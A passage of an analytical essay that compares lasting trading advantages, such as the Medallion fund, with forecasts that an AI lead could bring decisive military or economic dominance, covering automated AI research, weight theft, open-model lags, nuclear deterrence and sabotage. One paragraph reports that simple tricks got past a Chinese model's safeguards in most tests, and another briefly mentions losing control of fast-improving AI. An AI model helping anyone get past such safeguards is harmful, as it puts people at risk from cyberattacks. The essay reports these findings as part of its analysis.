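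An exchange could also make small advantages in speed almost worthless by changing its rules. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders and matching them in an auction at regular intervals, such as every 100 milliseconds. A firm that was 5 microseconds faster would then benefit only if the news arrived in the last moments before an auction, when it could get an order in and its rivals could not. The chance of that is

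5 microseconds ÷ 100 milliseconds = 1 in 20,000

In all other cases, the firms would compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. As of 2021, regulators had investigated high-speed trading in several countries but had not agreed on what to do about it.

### The Medallion fund

The best evidence that a trading advantage can last is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. Medallion uses computers to find patterns in prices. Before fees, it returned an average of 66 per cent a year from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Bradford Cornell, the professor in the title, had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had never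 seen a comparable record.

Renaissance's very high fees reduced what investors received. Voronoi's *Jim Simons' Medallion Fund vs. S&P 500 Returns* reports an average return of 39.2 per cent a year after fees, within the 35 to 40 per cent range given in Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). With all gains reinvested, $100 held in the fund from 1988 to 2018 would have grown to $2.1 million after fees, compared with $398.7 million before fees (Cornell, quoted in PWL Capital, 2020).

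Most of these figures come from one book, Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), and outsiders cannot check them in detail. If they are roughly right, luck is a very poor explanation for them. A fund with a 70 per cent chance of making money each year would do so 31 years in a row about once in 63,000 attempts, and most funds that managed it would have earned far less than 66 per cent.

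Medallion could profit from being right only slightly more than half the time if it made enough bets. Aquilina and colleagues note that Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the firm, said the fund was right 50.75 per cent of the time. If the bets were independent and of equal size, 10,000 of them would produce 150 more wins than losses on average. The typical random variation would be about 100, leaving a 7 per cent chance of an overall loss. On a million bets, the average surplus would be 15,000 and the typical variation only 1,000, so a loss would be almost impossible. SOSUS used the same principle when it averaged thousands of measurements to pick out a submarine's faint tone.

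Secrecy probably helped preserve the advantage. Renaissance's employees are legally barred from revealing how the fund works, and The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* says that even Zuckerman's book reveals little about its systems. Academic signals lost much of their value after they were published, but Medallion's rivals had no comparable account of its methods. The firm also kept finding new uses for those methods. According to PWL Capital, Medallion took off in 1995, when Mercer and his colleague Peter Brown successfully applied them to shares.

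Nobody outside Renaissance Technologies knows whether the individual signals used by its Medallion fund lasted. The same patterns may have worked for thirty years, but it is more likely that the staff replaced each one as it faded, since published signals also faded. If so, Medallion's lasting advantage was its ability to find new patterns rather than any single pattern.

### Why Medallion could not reinvest all its gains

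Medallion's advantage weakens as the fund grows, so its owners could not use it to increase their wealth indefinitely. Quant Enthusiasts (2026) report that, for this reason, the firm limits the fund to roughly $10 billion and pays out the profits to its insiders every year. The fund has been closed to outside investors for many years, though sources date the closure to 1993, 2003 or about 2005.

The reason is that large trades move prices. Suppose a computer correctly finds that a share is 0.1 per cent too cheap, and that each $1 million of buying reduces the profit margin on the whole purchase by 0.01 percentage points. If *Q* is the amount bought in millions of dollars, then

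profit = Q × (0.1% − 0.01% × Q)

A purchase of $5 million makes $2,500, the most this opportunity can yield. A purchase of $8 million makes only $1,600, and one of $10 million makes nothing because the buyer has pushed the price up to its correct level. The forecast in this example is already perfect, so a better computer would not help. The trader can earn more only by finding more errors, and other people make a limited number of them.

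The effect on growth is enormous. If $10 billion could earn 39.2 per cent a year with all the gains reinvested, it would grow to about $273 billion in ten years and $7.5 trillion in twenty:

$10 billion × 1.392²⁰ ≈ $7,500 billion

With Medallion held at $10 billion, the same return lets it pay its owners $3.9 billion a year, or about $78 billion over twenty years. They can invest that money elsewhere, but presumably at much lower returns, since otherwise they would have less reason to limit the fund's size.

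Renaissance could still spend some of its profits on researchers and computers, which may be how it stayed ahead for so long. Its knowledge would then have compounded, but the capacity limit kept its capital from compounding too. A trading firm also needs other people to trade with. Medallion profits from small mistakes in the prices that millions of investors together set, and it would have nothing left to exploit if it drove those investors out of the market.

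## What forecasts of AI-driven dominance assume

The Medallion fund could not reinvest all its gains because its own trades moved prices. Forecasters who expect AI to bring dominance see no comparable limit. They think better AI will help build still better AI, then design weapons and run factories. Politicians have adopted the idea too. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha (2026) reported in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

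### Five premises and who holds them

The case for a decisive AI lead has five premises:

1. AI will greatly speed up AI research.
2. The leader's margin over its rivals will then widen.
3. Rivals will not manage to copy the leader's systems in time.
4. The leader will turn better AI into military or economic power.
5. That power will overcome nuclear deterrence.

Aschenbrenner makes most of this argument in Situational Awareness. He imagines billions of automated scientists working day and night, and thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American lead over Iraq in 1991. In a rapid "intelligence explosion", a lead of a few months might be enough. But he warned in 2024 that American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their algorithms or finished models, which would wipe out the lead.

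In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly", leaving its rivals at its mercy. But they expect those rivals to sabotage the project before it gets that far.

AI companies have made similar predictions. Amadori and colleagues quote an investor pitch in which Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable one.

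It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each of them combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Someone might agree that AI will automate research but expect this to take decades. If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be

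0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent

The numbers are only illustrative, and there could be other routes to dominance. For example, a country might become dominant without any AI self-improvement if it had far more computer chips than anyone else.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that needs no people. They imagine an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a human, so that ten thousand copies would do the work of a million researchers. They suggest that even a tenfold increase in the overall pace of research would fit a decade of progress into a year.

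A million extra researchers might produce only a tenfold gain because some of the work would still go at its old speed. If *f* is the share of research time that AI takes over and *s* is how many times faster it does that share, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If automated work runs 100 times faster, automating half the work only about doubles the overall pace, and a tenfold gain requires automating about 91 per cent. Manual work also limited the gain from Hollerith's machines in the St Louis trial, where clerks still had to punch every card by hand.

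Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. If the other 12 per cent of code changes had once taken 12 per cent of the staff's time and now took none, the speed-up would be about 14 per cent (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14). The true figure could be higher, because steering a change often takes a person less time than writing it.

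A few weeks later, however, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He was using the term for AI that helps build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than research without people. Both statements could therefore be true, especially if AI's contribution grew during the autumn. The October report is better evidence because it gave measurements, but it came from a company that may have wanted to calm fears of runaway AI, whereas an executive discussing new products has an incentive to play up AI's progress.

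Outside tests also suggest that full automation had not arrived by the autumn. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded that AI could "not yet" automate this work. These results describe particular models at particular dates and may not hold for long.

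Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had driven the recent growth in AI capabilities more than extra computing power had. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Growth driven by algorithms makes rapid self-improvement more plausible, because an AI can invent a better algorithm without waiting for a new data centre. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips.

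### Would a small lead widen?

Even if AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the work each new improvement requires. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research it can do in a month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75 per cent as long, and progress speeds up. If the first doubling took a year, the endless series would in theory fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, it takes 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.

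Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call this a key uncertainty in *Against racing to AGI*. They cite the argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They also accept that algorithmic progress might avoid diminishing returns, because each new system could find further improvements.

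Even if progress did accelerate, the gap between leader and follower would depend on when the follower accelerated too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides figures for a simple illustration. It reports that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The leaders can therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long

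Suppose the leader automates its research and its doubling time falls to 0.55 months. A rival that must reach the same point on its own gets there 4.4 months later. By then the leader has doubled eight more times, and its models can handle tasks 256 times as long as the rival's can. The rival then improves at the same rate, so it stays 4.4 months behind and the ratio stays at 256. If the rival had bought or stolen the automated researcher on the first day, the ratio would still be 1.74, and the lag would have shrunk to about two weeks.

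This is why Aschenbrenner says a few months might be decisive and worries so much about theft. A lead of 4.4 months is small at today's pace but would be enormous during an intelligence explosion, if rivals could not copy the system that caused it. The leader would also have to use its advantage within those months, because a rival following the same path would soon have the capabilities the leader had used to threaten it.

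Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step would be decisive. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels and suggest that level 30 might dominate level 15 but would not dominate level 29. Their objection is persuasive if progress is gradual. In the illustration above, however, eight doublings pass before the rival begins to accelerate, so the leader could be many levels ahead.

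### How innovations spread between rivals

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Armed forces may have to retrain their people, change who gets promoted and give up methods that used to work. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies ever copied them. Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1942 the American and Japanese navies were using carriers more effectively. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz expected uses that came from the commercial market to spread quickly and give the first user little lasting benefit, and specialised military uses to spread more slowly.

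In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had an equivalent about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's closest counterpart, the J-20, followed in 2017. China took that long despite extensive espionage, and it had trouble developing a suitable engine. Stolen blueprints don't include the experience of the engineers and factory workers who solved thousands of small problems. The Soviet Union had the same difficulty with quiet submarines.

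An AI model is easier to steal than a fighter aircraft because the finished product is a file. It consists mainly of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 2.2 hours. The copy works as well as the original on suitable chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would keep out a determined attack by a leading state.

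Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) lists other channels, including published research, leaks and people who change jobs. In 2022, 47 per cent of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China. A country that shut these researchers out to protect its secrets would also slow its own research.

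Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies to the skill of training the next model. A thief who gets only the weights has a copy of today's system, and the leader will soon have a better one. The leader loses that protection if the stolen model can itself do AI research, as the forecast assumes. The more completely AI replaces human researchers, the more of the leader's know-how the stolen weights contain.

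Chips are much harder to copy than models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both countries had the same model and used all those chips to run it, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on the quality of its AI and the number of chips that run it. A lead in chips could last for years after the models had spread, although it is mostly a lead in money and industry.

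### How far ahead the leaders were in late 2026

The easiest lead to measure is the one over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

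| Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | General | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model (Raschka) | General | 177 days |
| Open models (Mozilla) | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an open-weight model available since November had matched a closed model from June in simulated attacks on computer networks, and concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

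These lags rise and fall with release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. If a follower were always 64 days behind at release and released a model every six months, its average lag would be about five months. Earlier open models show no clear trend in their lag at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

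A lag of this kind can understate or overstate the true gap. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the gap longer. But a rival government may also have unpublished models, so it could be closer to the leader than the table implies. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, open models would be much less useful for estimating what China could do.

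Abiri measured the American lead over China differently. On a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If the decline was steady, the gap halved about every five months:

13 × ln 2 ÷ ln(9.3 ÷ 1.7) ≈ 5.3 months

At that rate the American lead would have been about 0.1 per cent by December 2026, but the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI found show that it did not vanish in this way. Some of the convergence Abiri reports probably came from tests that had become too easy. On one general knowledge test the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but two models that both score near the maximum cannot have very different scores. Abiri is right that the United States did not widen its lead despite having far more chips and private investment. The evidence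 from 2026 suggests that the United States keeps renewing a lead of a few months.

Anthropic's prediction to investors has not come true so far. In October 2026, its Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November, but the order has changed too often for any of the three companies to be out of reach. The prediction concerned later generations of models, so supporters can still say it is too early to tell.

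### What Anthropic did with a lead of five months

The best example of an attempt to use such a lead comes from cybersecurity. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this Chinese open-weight model had similar abilities. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 to be a capable attacker.

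The head start let defenders repair software before attackers had an equivalent tool. But finding flaws faster does little good until users install the repairs, and this limit would apply to other uses of AI. A repair shows a skilled reader where the flaw was, and users often take weeks to install it. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

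Anthropic still restricts access to its strongest cyber model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos, while the general public gets the same underlying model with strong safeguards. Such restrictions can slow misuse and distillation, but they can't stop another company from training a model that does the same things.

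### From better AI to military and economic power

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can become military dominance is the 1991 Gulf War. He attributes the Coalition's low losses to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and aircraft. Biddle's simulations suggest that Iraqi mistakes were also necessary for such a lopsided result, so the war is weaker evidence than it looks. The Coalition had also spent years building the equipment, and better designs alone would not have been enough.

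Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and international politics, argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. The United States spread machine tools through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, and became the stronger economic power. On this view, a country that invents the best AI could fall behind one that uses slightly worse AI in more factories and offices.

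Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the same reasoning to armed forces in *Engines of power* (2023), using electricity as the main example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on that work to argue that an AI lead is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because strength still depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that adoption trails invention by decades in uses where mistakes can kill people.

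In their 2026 article with Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that advanced AI will transform society but expect people and organisations to set the pace. They give the example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. They want to find out whether computer simulations or new rules could shorten the trials. Armed forces face similar delays in testing weapons, training units and persuading commanders to trust a new system. A government that feared defeat might shorten these delays, as governments have done in major wars.

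Supporters of the dominance argument reply that AI will do the converting as well. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, robots replace factory workers and build more robots, and output grows by tens of per cent a year. This would be a real break with the past, since every earlier information advantage depended on people to act on it. But it would take time. If one economy grew by 30 per cent a year and another by 3 per cent, the first would gain a factor of

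(1.30 ÷ 1.03)² ≈ 1.6 in two years
(1.30 ÷ 1.03)¹⁰ ≈ 10 in ten years

Aschenbrenner allows up to a decade for the leader to leave others far behind. This would require its rivals to go without similar AI and robots for most of that time, but the leads measured in 2026 last only a few months.

Hacking is the most plausible way to turn an AI lead into dominance quickly, because it needs computers rather than factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might disable another country's armed forces this way before anyone built new weapons. The events of 2026 show that AI can find and exploit flaws on its own, but disabling an entire military is far harder. Some military systems are not connected to any outside network, and operators would start disconnecting others once an attack began.

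### Nuclear deterrence and sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its enemies in most conflicts but could not stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance is much easier to imagine, since an AI that could wreck a country's power grid might provide it even if that country kept its nuclear missiles.

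Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove the missiles too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that escaped. Detailed studies of submarine detection give little support to the first part of this plan. The interceptors would have to be almost perfect. If a defence stopped each of 1,000 warheads with a probability of 99.9 per cent, independently of the rest, its chance of stopping them all would be

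0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

Firing several interceptors at each warhead would improve the odds only if they did not all fail for the same reason, such as being fooled by the same decoy. Nobody could fully test such a defense before relying on it. Both Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might find a method no one has thought of. That can't be ruled out, but the possibility alone is not evidence that such a method exists.

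Rivals can also respond without catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable any AI project that threatens to dominate them, and they call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival might bribe an employee to damage a model, hack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Moving the chips underground would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave them open to hackers and insiders.

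This kind of deterrence works only if rivals notice the danger in time. Satellite images can reveal a huge data centre but not a better algorithm. Kaplan remarked that outsiders usually overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models, which suggests that they are poor at judging an AI project by its size. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

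Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions under which superintelligence would give a decisive advantage also make it dangerous to pursue. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence brought a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. But if nuclear-armed rivals know a sudden leap is coming, they have good reason to attack first. The leader is also most likely to lose control of an AI that improves so fast. And if the project succeeds, a few people in the leading country will hold power that democratic institutions may be unable to check.

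For these reasons Katzke and Futerman think that states would prefer mutual restraint even to winning a race. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth

3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Restraint is then the better choice if *p* is above one-half, so a reliable way to check on the rival could prevent the race. Those who favour racing rank the outcomes differently. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this view, racing alone is the best outcome, and a state should race whatever its rival does.

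Aschenbrenner does not believe an agreement would last, because either side could gain too much by breaking it. He wants the United States and its allies to get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. The plan is weakest before the offer, when China would have to watch its rival approach a decisive advantage and trust that a fair deal would follow. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, reports that one explanation for the Soviet refusal is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

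### Where the historical comparison fails

No earlier information advantage was as broad as an advanced AI's could be. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read a U-boat's orders but could not design a better escort ship. A general AI might do both, and might also find a new way to locate submarines if the enemy changed its ciphers, so a single countermeasure would not make it useless. But a leader seeking such a broad advantage also has to overcome many separate obstacles, since progress in software, drugs and shipbuilding depends on different tests, materials and people.

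Self-improvement is the most important difference between AI and the historical cases. IBM and the US Navy used their gains to extend their leads, but they still needed human engineers, whom they could hire and train only slowly. If AI did the engineers' work, a developer could add as many AI researchers as its chips could run. The historical record contains no example of this, so it can't show that such a lead would fade as the others did, and it doesn't support the claim that the lead would last. The steady pace DeepMind reported in October suggests AI development was still following the historical pattern, but that could change within a few years.

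The historical comparisons used to support forecasts of dominance have problems too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The Spanish had better weapons, but they also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the Aztec population. The Gulf War and the atomic bomb are also poor guides to how fast rivals could copy an AI lead, because tanks and uranium are harder to copy than a file. Even so, the bomb's secrets leaked. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project, which concludes that the key ideas behind powerful AI would probably leak just as fast under similar security.

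The leading AI developers are also private companies with customers around the world. A government that built atomic bombs could keep them all, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pay for their chips partly by selling access to their models, and any customer could try to distill those models into its own. Hollerith had similar reasons to sell his tabulators to any government that would pay. An AI company that wanted to keep a decisive lead might have to stop selling its best model, and would then need a government or very patient investors to fund the next one.
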